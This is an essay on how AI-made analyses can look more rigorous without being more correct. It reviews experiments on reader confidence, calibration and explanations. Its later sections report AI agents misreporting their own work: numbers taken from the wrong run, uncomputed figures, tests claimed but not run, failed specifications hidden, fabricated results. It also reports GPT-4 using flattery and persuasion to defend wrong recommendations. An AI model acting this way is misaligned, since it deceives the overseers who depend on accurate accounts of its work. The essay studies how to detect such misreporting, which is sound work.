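# When AI makes analyses more elaborate without making them more correct

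## What makes an analysis elaborate, convincing or correct

An analysis turns data and assumptions into a conclusion people can act on, for example that a medicine works or that a training course repays its cost. Extending an analysis used to take skilled labour. Spreadsheets, regression software and financial models made it cheaper, and AI systems now produce long, well-formatted and technically dense analyses at almost no cost, though some of these look correct when they are wrong.

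Elaboration is the length, detail, variables, modelling steps or technical apparatus that an analyst adds to an analysis. Some of it makes the conclusion more likely to be correct. Apparent rigor means features that make the work look careful without making the conclusion more likely to be correct. The same analysis can contain both, and an overseer (the person or body that must decide whether to rely on it) often cannot tell them apart by reading.

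Polish used to help overseers a little in judging an analysis. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that a polished scientific manuscript once suggested that its author had at least spent time on it, and that this hint disappears once every manuscript looks equally professional. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that generative AI destroys the correlation between looking convincing and being true. Both arguments imply that readers can now infer less from polish, but not that polished work has become worse.

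The systems are built on language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write prose and computer code on request. By itself, a language model only produces text. *Sapien* (2026) describes the loop that lets it do more. A control program gives the model the task and the history so far, the model either names the next tool to use or ends the task, and the tool's result is added to the history. An AI analyst is a language model with tools that carries out an analysis from data to written report. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave their AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis, the quantity to estimate, and tools to run code and edit files. Each AI analyst then cleaned the data, chose the variables and the statistical model, and wrote up the result without human intervention.

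### An invented report on job training

Suppose a regional labour office has paid for a training programme for 1,200 people and must decide whether to renew it. The office gives its wage records to an AI analyst and gets back a 40-page report. The analyst concludes that the programme raised wages by $1,912 a year per trainee. To support this, it provides several regressions, a spreadsheet that puts the cost at $4,300 per trainee, and a five-year forecast in which the gain persists and the programme returns $2.22 for every dollar spent.

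The report is invented, but similar ones exist. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) describes a University of Zurich project whose AI agents had written 1,000 complete papers on the effects of economic policies by mid-April 2026.

An official at the labour office can measure how elaborate the 40-page analysis is by counting its pages, variables and steps. To measure how convincing it is, the official can ask a reader to state their confidence in the conclusion as a probability. Whether the conclusion is correct depends on what the trainees would have earned without the course, which nobody observed.

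Whether an analysis is right also depends on which claim is meant. *Phantom Evidence* says that a single prediction, a method or a general claim can be true, and the training report contains all three. The report's headline, that the programme raised wages, could be true even if the wage forecast for year five turned out to be wrong. It could also be true by luck, despite an unsound method. And if the programme had raised wages by $50 a year, the headline would be true, but renewing the programme on financial grounds would still be a mistake. Below, "right" refers to the headline.

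Knowing whether an analysis has two of these three properties isn't enough to tell whether it has the third. Each cell below contains an invented version of the report, and all of them reach the same conclusion.

| Report and reader | The programme did raise wages | The programme did not raise wages |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate, and the official trusts it | The 40 pages allow for the trainees' low starting wages, which a plain comparison would miss. | The 40 pages rest on a comparison group that differed from the trainees in a way no table shows. |
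| Elaborate, and the official doubts it | The official loses the thread among the tables and sets the work aside. | Two tables give different totals, and the official sends the work back. |
| Plain, and the official trusts it | One page: a lottery allotted the places, and the winners later earned more than the losers. | One page: trainees earned more after the course than before. So did everybody else that year. |
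| Plain, and the official doubts it | The same lottery page, which the official thinks too simple to be serious. | One page of praise from four former trainees. |

Readers who distrust padding can easily start to distrust complexity too, even when it makes an analysis more correct. Suppose trainees earned $22,000 on average before a course and $26,900 after it, while a group of untrained workers went from $26,000 to $29,000. Comparing only the wages after the course puts the trainees $2,100 behind, as if the course had harmed them. An analyst who also subtracts each group's starting wage finds that the trainees gained $4,900 and the others $3,000, a difference of $1,900 in the trainees' favour. This extra step, which economists call difference-in-differences, reverses the conclusion, and the new conclusion is correct if the trainees would also have gained $3,000 without the course. The regressions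 in the invented report refine the same comparison and arrive at $1,912.

Suppose instead that many trainees had enrolled shortly after losing a good job. Their wages of $22,000 were temporarily low and would have risen by $4,900 even without a course. Every figure in the report would be the same, but its conclusion would be wrong.

A plot of both groups' wages over several earlier years would help here, because it would show whether they had been moving together. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) uses this method as its example. Re-running the estimate with a different mathematical form is useful, but it is the wrong check to report if nobody has plotted the trends. A table of such re-runs makes the training report look well tested without checking whether the two groups' wages had been moving together. The same table would be worth having if the mathematical form were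 in doubt, so whether a feature is apparent rigor depends on where an analysis is likely to fail.

A longer presentation is also different from a more complex model. An analyst can spread a three-variable regression over 40 pages, or fit a model with 300 variables and report the result in one line. Extra pages don't change the estimate, but they can change what the reader believes and, if they document the work, what the reader can check. Extra variables and modelling steps change the estimate itself, making it more or less accurate. Evidence that readers trust long reports too much would therefore not show whether complex models predict badly.

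### The statistics in the report

A regression fits an equation to data. A simple one for the training programme would be:

wage gain = a + b × trained + c × age + d × schooling + error

Here "trained" is 1 for a trainee and 0 for anyone else, and the software sets a, b, c and d so that the equation fits the recorded gains as closely as possible. The coefficient b is the average difference in wage gain between trainees and untrained people of the same age and schooling. In the report it is $1,912. Calling b the effect of the programme assumes that the two groups don't differ in any other important way.

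The report gives this coefficient a p-value of 0.01. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's official position, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. So if the programme had no effect and every other assumption held, a difference at least as far from zero as $1,912 would occur about once in a hundred times. This does not mean there is a 1% chance that the programme did nothing. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the calculation assumes the whole model is correct, including the assumption that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. A small p-value indicates that the data fit the assumptions poorly, but not whether the faulty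 assumption is "no effect" or another, such as the choice of comparison group.

A confidence interval gives a range instead of a single number. The 95% interval in the report runs from $462 to $3,362 and contains the effect sizes that a test on the same data would not reject at the usual threshold of 0.05. Greenland and colleagues explain that, over many valid applications, 95% of the intervals the method produces will contain the true effect. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

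A specification is one complete set of choices about the data, variables, model and test in a statistical analysis. (AI safety researchers often use the word differently, as in the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), where it means a definition of how a system should behave.) The AI analyst in the example had to decide, among other things, whether to drop people who moved away and whether to measure wages after one year or two. Five such choices with two options each make 32 specifications, and a competent economist might defend any of them. If the programme had no effect and each test were otherwise sound, on average 1.6 of the 32 would still have a p-value below 0.05. If a report gives only one of these results, readers can't tell whether its author ran other specifications. This is why Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose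 how many analyses they ran and how they selected the ones they report.

An out-of-sample test judges a model on data that were not used to build it. The labour office could have the forecasting model built on wages up to 2024 and compare its predictions with the wages people earned in 2025. The test is useful because a model can fit its own data closely by matching chance patterns that don't recur in new data. It is of limited use for the training report, though, because a model may predict trainees' wages very well and still be wrong about whether the course affected them.

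### Precision and accuracy

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which keeps the international vocabulary of measurement, defines *measurement accuracy* as closeness to the true value and *measurement precision* as closeness among repeated measurements. It notes under the definition of precision that people sometimes use "precision" when they mean accuracy.

If the true effect of the programme is $2,100, "somewhere around $2,000" is accurate but vague. If the true effect is zero, $1,912 is badly inaccurate, and writing it as $1,912.37 adds digits without making it more precise or accurate.

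More data would solve only part of this problem. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) separates statistical imprecision, which comes from observing only a sample, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. Four times as many people in the study would roughly halve the interval around $1,912, to about $1,187 to $2,637. But if the whole difference came from trainees who were recovering from a lost job, the true effect would be zero, and the narrower interval would exclude it more firmly than before. Manski criticizes policy analysis for routinely making exact predictions that rest on fragile assumptions.

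### Calibration and discrimination

When a reader or a machine states confidence as a probability, one can compare it with what turns out to be true in two ways. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls this ability metacognitive sensitivity.

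*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two hypothetical models to distinguish calibration from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Model A states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to discard. Model B gets 80% right, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 88%, which is 8 points too high, but keeping only the answers at 95% would remove every mistake.

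A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5, no better than chance, and Model B scores 1. An overseer has reason to want both calibration and discrimination. Servajean and Servajean (2026) write in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that poor calibration leads the user to misread a confidence score, and that a score with no discrimination carries no information.

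The same measures apply to the official reading the 40-page report. Discrimination, or how well the official's confidence separates right reports from wrong ones, doesn't change if elaboration raises confidence in both equally, but it falls if good formatting raises confidence in wrong reports more. To measure it, a tester needs a set of reports already known to be right or wrong.

### The question

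When a tool makes analyses more elaborate, does overseers' confidence rise more than accuracy, and how could an overseer know? Suppose analysts answer 100 questions with and without the tool. Let A be the percentage of conclusions that are right, and C the overseers' average confidence, in per cent, that they are right. The rise in C minus the rise in A measures how much more confidence rose than accuracy.

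Suppose an AI tool raises the accuracy of analyses from 60% to 70%, while overseers' confidence in them rises from 60% to 90%. Confidence now exceeds accuracy by 20 points, even though the tool improved the analyses. An overseer might do well to keep using the tool but trust each result less. If accuracy instead rose from 60% to 80% and confidence only from 60% to 65%, overseers would be rejecting good work. Starting levels also matter. If overseers began with 50% confidence in work that was right 70% of the time, and both figures rose to 75%, they would be better calibrated even though confidence rose by 25 points and accuracy by only 5.

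The second half of the question is harder because the official has one report, a few hours to audit it, and no list of true answers. The official cannot tell from averages over 100 questions which kind of report this is. The official needs checks whose results would depend on whether the programme worked or the trainees were merely recovering from a lost job. Both groups' wages in the years before enrolment could provide such a check, but another ten regressions on the same two years of wages could not.

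## Measuring whether extra analysis improves decisions or only confidence

For more than thirty years, experimenters have been testing whether analytical tools raise people's confidence more than their performance, first with planning software and lately with AI. Researchers give everyone the same task, randomly choose who gets the tool, and record performance and confidence separately. Performance may be the cost of a production plan or the share of questions a person gets right. People state their confidence before they learn how they did.

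Measures of confidence differ in what they capture. Some experimenters ask for the probability that an answer is right, which they can compare directly with the share of right answers. Many instead ask for a rating from 1 to 7, which they can't compare directly with accuracy. A rise from 4.5 to 5.3 on such a scale shows that people became more confident, but not whether they became overconfident. Others ask only whether the tool helped, but a planner can find a tool helpful and still doubt the plan.

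### What-if analysis and the illusion of control

What-if analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how its results change. *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* (Davis, Kottemann and colleagues, 1996) ranks it among the most widely used features of decision-support software. The labour office could try it on the forecast in its training report. If the $1,912 gain lasts five years, the programme returns $2.22 for each dollar of its $4,300 cost. The return falls to $1.33 if the gain lasts three years and to $0.89, a loss, if it lasts two. An official who works through these cases learns how much the return depends on the duration of the gain, but the spreadsheet contains no evidence about how long the gain will last.

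In *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991) tested what-if analysis on a simulated production-scheduling task. About half of the participants performed better with it and the rest performed worse, yet all but one reported that it had helped their decisions. Participants kept believing in the tool even after seeing results that showed they had done worse with it.

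Even if what-if analysis had no effect, luck would put about half of its users ahead and half behind, so a split like this doesn't show that the tool suits some people and not others. Either way, nearly everyone believed the tool had helped them, though only about half of them could have benefited.

Davis and Kottemann then ran two production-planning experiments, published in 1994 as *User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness*. What-if analysis made no significant difference to decision quality compared with working unaided, but users rated it significantly more effective. Davis and Kottemann also offered a decision rule, a fixed formula that turns figures such as current stock and expected demand into a production level. Following the rule would have saved money, but users saw no significant difference in effectiveness between it and what-if analysis. Davis and colleagues pointed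 out in 1996 that overrating a tool is therefore costly even when the tool does no harm, because satisfied users may pass over a better one.

According to the same paper, some earlier studies of decision-support software found gains, some found losses and many found no difference. This is not very surprising, because what-if analysis computes the consequences only of the plans a user thinks of trying, given the demand the user assumes. It doesn't search for the best plan or improve the demand forecast, so it can help only where working out consequences is the hard part.

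The "illusion of control" may explain why extra analysis makes people more confident. The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the phrase in a 1975 paper of that name, which included an experiment with $1 lottery tickets. Some office workers chose their own ticket and others were given one. When Langer's team later asked what they would sell it for, the choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Choosing a ticket didn't affect the odds, but it resembled the kind of action that improves them in a game of skill.

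Typing scenarios into a model may work in the same way. Davis and colleagues called this active involvement. They also suggested that people who have looked at many simulated outcomes, some of them good, may find success easier to imagine and so judge it more likely. To test the two explanations separately, they proposed an experiment in which some people would enter ten scenarios without seeing the predicted results and others would see the results without entering anything.

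In a laboratory experiment reported in *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, Kahai, Solieri and Felo (1998) found that taking an active part in building the model and entering the data inflated people's expectations of success, as did familiarity with running the model. These higher expectations were not associated with any difference in performance. People who expected more success were less inclined to think further before deciding, and when they did want more work, they tended to prefer refining their existing model to building another. In the training example, that would mean adding variables to the regression while leaving the comparison group unchanged.

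A cash-management experiment was more reassuring. In *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence* (Melone, McGuire and colleagues, 1993), people managed a company's liquid assets for 24 periods, and half of them had a what-if tool that they could use or ignore. The researchers took four measures of confidence at eight points. In general, neither performance nor confidence differed significantly between the groups. However, the best-performing and worst-performing quarters of the tool group were both more confident than the matching quarters of the control group. Greater confidence among the worst performers is worrying, but this subgroup finding deserves less weight because the main comparison showed no significant difference.

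Melone and colleagues also found that participants looked more overconfident on rating scales than when they were asked about frequencies. Experiments may therefore disagree partly because researchers asked the question differently. The illusion of control is a real risk with what-if tools, and people who build spreadsheets also tend to be overconfident about the accuracy of their own work. But the 1993 result is a reason not to assume that every what-if tool produces the illusion.

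### More information, more confidence

People in the what-if experiments produced the extra analysis themselves, whereas an overseer usually just reads it. Reading alone can also raise confidence more than accuracy. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, eight of them practising clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 five-option questions about him and estimated their chance of being right. Between the first and last instalments, their confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, where guessing would score 20%.

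Tsai, Klayman and Hastie found the same pattern in three studies, which they reported in *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence* (2008). In one, football fans predicted the results of college games as they received more and more statistics about the teams. The researchers attribute the pattern to people's failure to allow for the limits on how much information they can combine. A fan may be right that the thirtieth statistic about a team is relevant but be unable to work it into a prediction that already rests on the first six.

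On this account, extra material can make readers overconfident even when all of it is relevant. For example, someone reading a 40-page report might count every table as a reason to believe its conclusions but be unable to use most of them.

### What explanations from AI systems do to readers

Most experiments on AI explanations hold the AI's answers fixed and vary the text around them, so they test how an analysis is presented, not the method behind it.

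*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of a language model's explanations. Participants read a question and the model's answer and explanation, then gave the probability that the answer was right. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version had about nine words, with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants' confidence rose with each step up in length, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the statistical test favoured "no difference" by about four to one.

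Participants' confidence fell when they read "I am not sure" and rose when they read "I am sure", but the models' ordinary explanations left out useful information. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for discrimination, while people reading the ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. Fluent reasoning doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones if the model produces it equally well for both, but the words "I am sure" do help if the model uses them mainly when it is right.

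Participants in that study ended up choosing the model's answer 82% of the time. Most of them had no expertise in the multiple-choice subjects, and the models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old. Both limitations restrict how far the sizes of these effects apply to an economist reading a current model's report.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed participants an AI's answer and its explanation separately. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles that required finding the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written rationale or a heatmap of the image regions that had most influenced the answer. They could change their own answer at each step, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

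| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but didn't raise their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence slightly, by 0.20 on a five-point scale, with no measured gain in accuracy. An experiment with 27 people could easily miss a modest gain. But Cohen and colleagues also looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong, where an explanation ought to help, and accuracy stayed at 33.67% there too.

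Explanations can also help and harm the same reader. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and had 308 adults answer eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Theta answered half of them correctly. Its responses gave the answer alone, or added an explanation, links to sources, or both.

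| Theta's response | Accuracy, Theta right | Accuracy, Theta wrong | Confidence (1–7), Theta right | Confidence (1–7), Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Seeing an explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta's answer, whether or not it was right. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, because the gain when Theta was right exceeded the loss when it was wrong. If the same effects held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the average gain would be about nine points, even though people would catch fewer of its errors than they would without an explanation. When an experiment reports only overall accuracy, readers can therefore mistake greater deference to a mostly reliable AI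 for better judgement.

Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. When Theta was right, people said they would ask one 71.4% of the time if it gave only an answer, but 28.2% of the time if it included an explanation. The drop was almost as large when Theta was wrong. This may be the more serious effect for an overseer, because follow-up questions often reveal errors.

Sources did better, raising accuracy both when Theta was right and when it was wrong, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More diligent participants may have been more likely to open sources, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the links. The links also raised confidence when Theta was wrong, as would be expected if they made its answers seem more rigorous.

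Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants who saw a contradictory explanation answered correctly 30.3% of the time, against 16.7% for those who saw a consistent one. With only three such questions, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the effect makes sense because the explanation about Brazil gave readers the figures they needed to reject it.

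### Asking for more justification

A reader who doubts an AI's answer can ask for more support, and a chatbot will supply it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics in its favour. Further questioning brought apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, then a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The recommendation did not change. The researchers called this pattern "persuasion bombing".

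Walsh reports that GPT-4 defended its suggestions even when they were wrong, so a recommendation can survive questioning without being right. When the consultants tried to check an analysis, GPT-4 elaborated on it. Conversation logs alone can't show how far the extra argument misled anyone. Researchers would also need a comparison group that got less argument in response to its challenges. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may respond to challenges differently. The researchers' practical advice, to check facts outside the chat, doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

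### Experiments in which explanations changed nothing, or helped

Several experiments from 2026 found that explanations did not increase users' confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.78 with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 5.70 with an explanation of its verdict. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that users welcomed explanations and spent time looking at them, but accepted no more advice and were no more confident in their decisions. It suggests that the explanations were not prominent or concise enough to have an effect.

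A larger experiment shows that explanations can increase people's reliance on AI without detectably changing their accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations did not detectably change accuracy or the relation between confidence and accuracy. But people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis found that much of the general increase in reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive text did not increase reliance further, perhaps because its exaggerations put people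 off.

The clearest benefit comes from the same paper as the visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, along with an AI's answers, six of them right and four wrong. Students who saw only the answers scored 48.5%. Students who also saw the AI's written rationale scored 72.5% and were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. They accepted 89.2% of its right answers, against 62.5% for the answer-only group, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, against 27.5%. So the rationale helped students tell right answers from wrong ones and didn't just make them more deferential, although they still failed to correct over half of the AI's errors.

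One likely reason is that an LSAT question puts the whole argument on the page, so a reader can check the rationale against it line by line. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check that way. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason, but caution that the two studies also differed in their models and in the quality of the explanations. Verbal form alone can't explain the difference, because students given rationales written by human experts for the LSAT questions scored only 55.5%.

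Seeing arguments both for and against an AI's answer may help readers who can't check the answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. Most of the problems were too hard for them, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer judged 53.8% of cases correctly. An explanation that argued only for the answer led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. With arguments for and against, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and judged 60.4% correctly.

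Palod and colleagues also conclude that the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, persuades readers without informing them. Their figures fit this conclusion poorly. People who saw the trace also judged 60.4% of cases correctly. They accepted 76% of right answers, against 61% for people who saw the answer alone, and about 55% of wrong answers, against 53% (calculated from the published rates). With only 25 people in each group making eight judgements each, chance could account for most of these differences, including the advantage of the two-sided explanation.

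Expert readers can use details that novices would miss. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped the teams abandon their own wrong answers 12% more often. But the players also trusted some of the wrong features. They tended to base their trust on surface similarity and the presence of quotations, whereas coherent reasoning was a sign that the AI was right.

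In most of these successes, readers could check the added text against material they already had or could easily get. Students could check the LSAT rationale against the argument in front of them, and anyone could check the figures for Brazil by working out the fraction. An argument against the answer helps in a related way, by telling the reader where to look. Readers can't check longer explanations this way when they don't know the subject. In the training report, a table of starting wages would be useful because the labour office could compare it with its own wage records, but the official would have no similar way to check three more paragraphs on the merits of regression.

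Swapping in an explanation written for something else, as a placebo, tests whether an explanation's content matters. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate how large the errors in electricity forecasts were, giving them no explanation, the right one, or one written for a different forecast. Mean confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. Accuracy was 45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8% respectively, with no significant differences. The rise in confidence from the mismatched explanation fell just short of statistical significance, and the result is not evidence about human readers. But the test would be easy to repeat with officials. If a methods section from a different report raised their confidence as much as the real one, they would be responding to the presence of a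 methods section rather than its content.

### When people learn from feedback

Readers may be able to revise their first impressions. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged an AI's answers using only its stated confidence. Participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and said whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so looking harder did not help. Participants learned whether their judgement was correct immediately after each of the 50 rounds.

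With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten as they learned to discount its confidence. In another condition, Li and Steyvers reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy still rose, from 42% to 69%, but 44% of the people in that condition failed to get above 60% in the later rounds. People seem to correct for exaggerated confidence more easily than for reversed confidence.

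This appears to conflict with the 1991 scheduling experiment, where feedback did not reduce people's faith in what-if analysis. The difference probably lies in what the feedback revealed. Li and Steyvers' participants got 50 plain verdicts on a single number in about nine minutes. A production scheduler's costs depend on demand and the scheduler's own choices as well as on the tool, so a bad result can always be blamed on something else. Li and Steyvers also made the signal unusually strong. Someone who used the AI's confidence perfectly could have judged 97% of cases correctly. In Gor and colleagues' quiz tournament, the AI partners' stated confidence was close to useless for settling disagreements with the human players. Yet the teams' error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds in which they discussed the AI's suggestions, so practice can help with weaker signals too, at least when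 each answer arrives within minutes.

The labour office will have to wait five years to learn what the trainees earned, and even then it won't know whether the course affected their earnings. It will probably take any rise in their wages as confirmation of the report.

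## Comparing the report with the record of the work

The official can learn now, rather than in five years, whether the AI analyst did the work it describes. The control program that runs the analyst can save a transcript, a full record of its steps, code and intermediate results. Human consultants rarely leave such a complete record. Comparing the report with the transcript is a sensible first check because the official can do it without knowing the true answer or much economics. It can also save the official from debating the choice of a regression that the AI analyst never ran.

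### Tracing a claim to the run that produced it

The official should take the transcript from the control program rather than ask the AI analyst to summarize it, because a summary would also need checking. A 40-page report may contain hundreds of numbers, but the decision on renewal depends on only a few, such as the $1,912 gain, its interval and the $4,300 cost. The official traces each of these to the run that produced it and confirms that the run used the people, the outcome and the model named in the report. The transcript should also contain a command and its output for each action the AI analyst describes, such as a test or an exclusion.

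The official also needs to list the runs in the transcript and check which are missing from the report, because working backwards from the report can't reveal what the AI analyst left out. A plan written before the first run makes this check easier, because any planned step without an output stands out.

Suppose the training report contained these four claims:

| Claim in the report | Record of the work | Mismatch |
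|---|---|---|
| The gain is $1,912 after excluding people who moved away. | The run that gave $1,912 included them. The run without them gave $1,240. | A real number from the wrong run |
| The course cost $4,300 per trainee. | No data file or output contains a cost. The figure first appears in the draft text. | A number never computed |
| Removing the highest earners did not change the result. | The code for this test exists, but no command ran it. | A test described but not run |
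| The result held in every specification. | The AI analyst ran 14 specifications and reported six. Five of the other eight had p-values above 0.05. | Failed attempts left out |

Searching the output files for each figure would expose the invented cost but not the misplaced $1,912, which is in the files. Misplaced numbers seem to be the more common problem. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from scientific papers written by AI agents. Of the 53 results they found without proper support, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six were not in the files at all. One agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method when the figure came from the baseline it was meant to beat. Another reported a "multiplier" of 1.57 that matched only a line recording a step's running time in seconds.

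A plain search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers because the files hold so many figures that almost any number appears somewhere in them. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues raised reported numbers by seven in the last decimal place, 88% of the altered numbers still matched an entry.

They therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. For example, a sentence about "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 matched an output labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The program repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered numbers, and certifies the original only if its words match well enough and it matches better than all ten. Human labellers agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it certified only about a third of the numbers that people could trace, and most of those it didn't certify were also properly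 supported. A failed match is a reason for a person, or one of the AI auditors tested in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), to check the number. It is not evidence that the number is false.

### How often write-ups claim more than the work shows

The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled came from a benchmark described in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Scientists from US national laboratories helped build it. Nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and an AI judge compared every submission with its code and logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The paper didn't match the code in 90 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agent claimed work it had not done in 68. Only two presented results typed into the code as if the code had computed them.

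Many of the discrepancies were small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another that reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. A submission failed if it missed even one criterion, so the 114 failures range from slips like these to reports of experiments that never took place.

The results also varied greatly between models. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none. These results call for caution because GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest. The pass rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, but the OpenAI agents' lead doesn't seem to come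 from a judge favouring its own maker.

Human reviewers examined the output of FARS, an automated system that wrote 166 papers on AI research at a cost of about $1,120 each. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, recruited volunteers with experience of peer review and gave them the code, logs and raw outputs. The volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 papers. They recorded a formal integrity problem in 47 reviews, affecting 39 papers, and 124 reviews described at least one kind of integrity failure. The most relevant kinds were:

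| Failure | Reviews describing it | Of these, reviews with a formal integrity flag |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty experimental design, including unfavourable runs left out | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictory numbers or statements within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Methods or baselines that did not exist as described | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 | 13 |

FARS had safeguards meant to prevent such failures. Before drafting a paper, one agent linked each central claim to the experiments behind it, and the system later checked the numbers against the source files. These safeguards may have helped, but an outside check was still needed.

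Reviewers flagged 28% of the FARS papers, while the judge in Lee and colleagues' benchmark failed 84% of submissions. We can infer little from this gap about which agents were more honest, because the FARS reviewers decided for themselves what was serious enough to flag, whereas the benchmark's judge failed a paper for any single lapse.

An AI analyst can also mislead without reporting a false number. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen, and gave each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training, and that Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, so chance alone would sometimes produce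 a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned these repeats only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described the new techniques in detail, though the techniques did little and drew on existing work.

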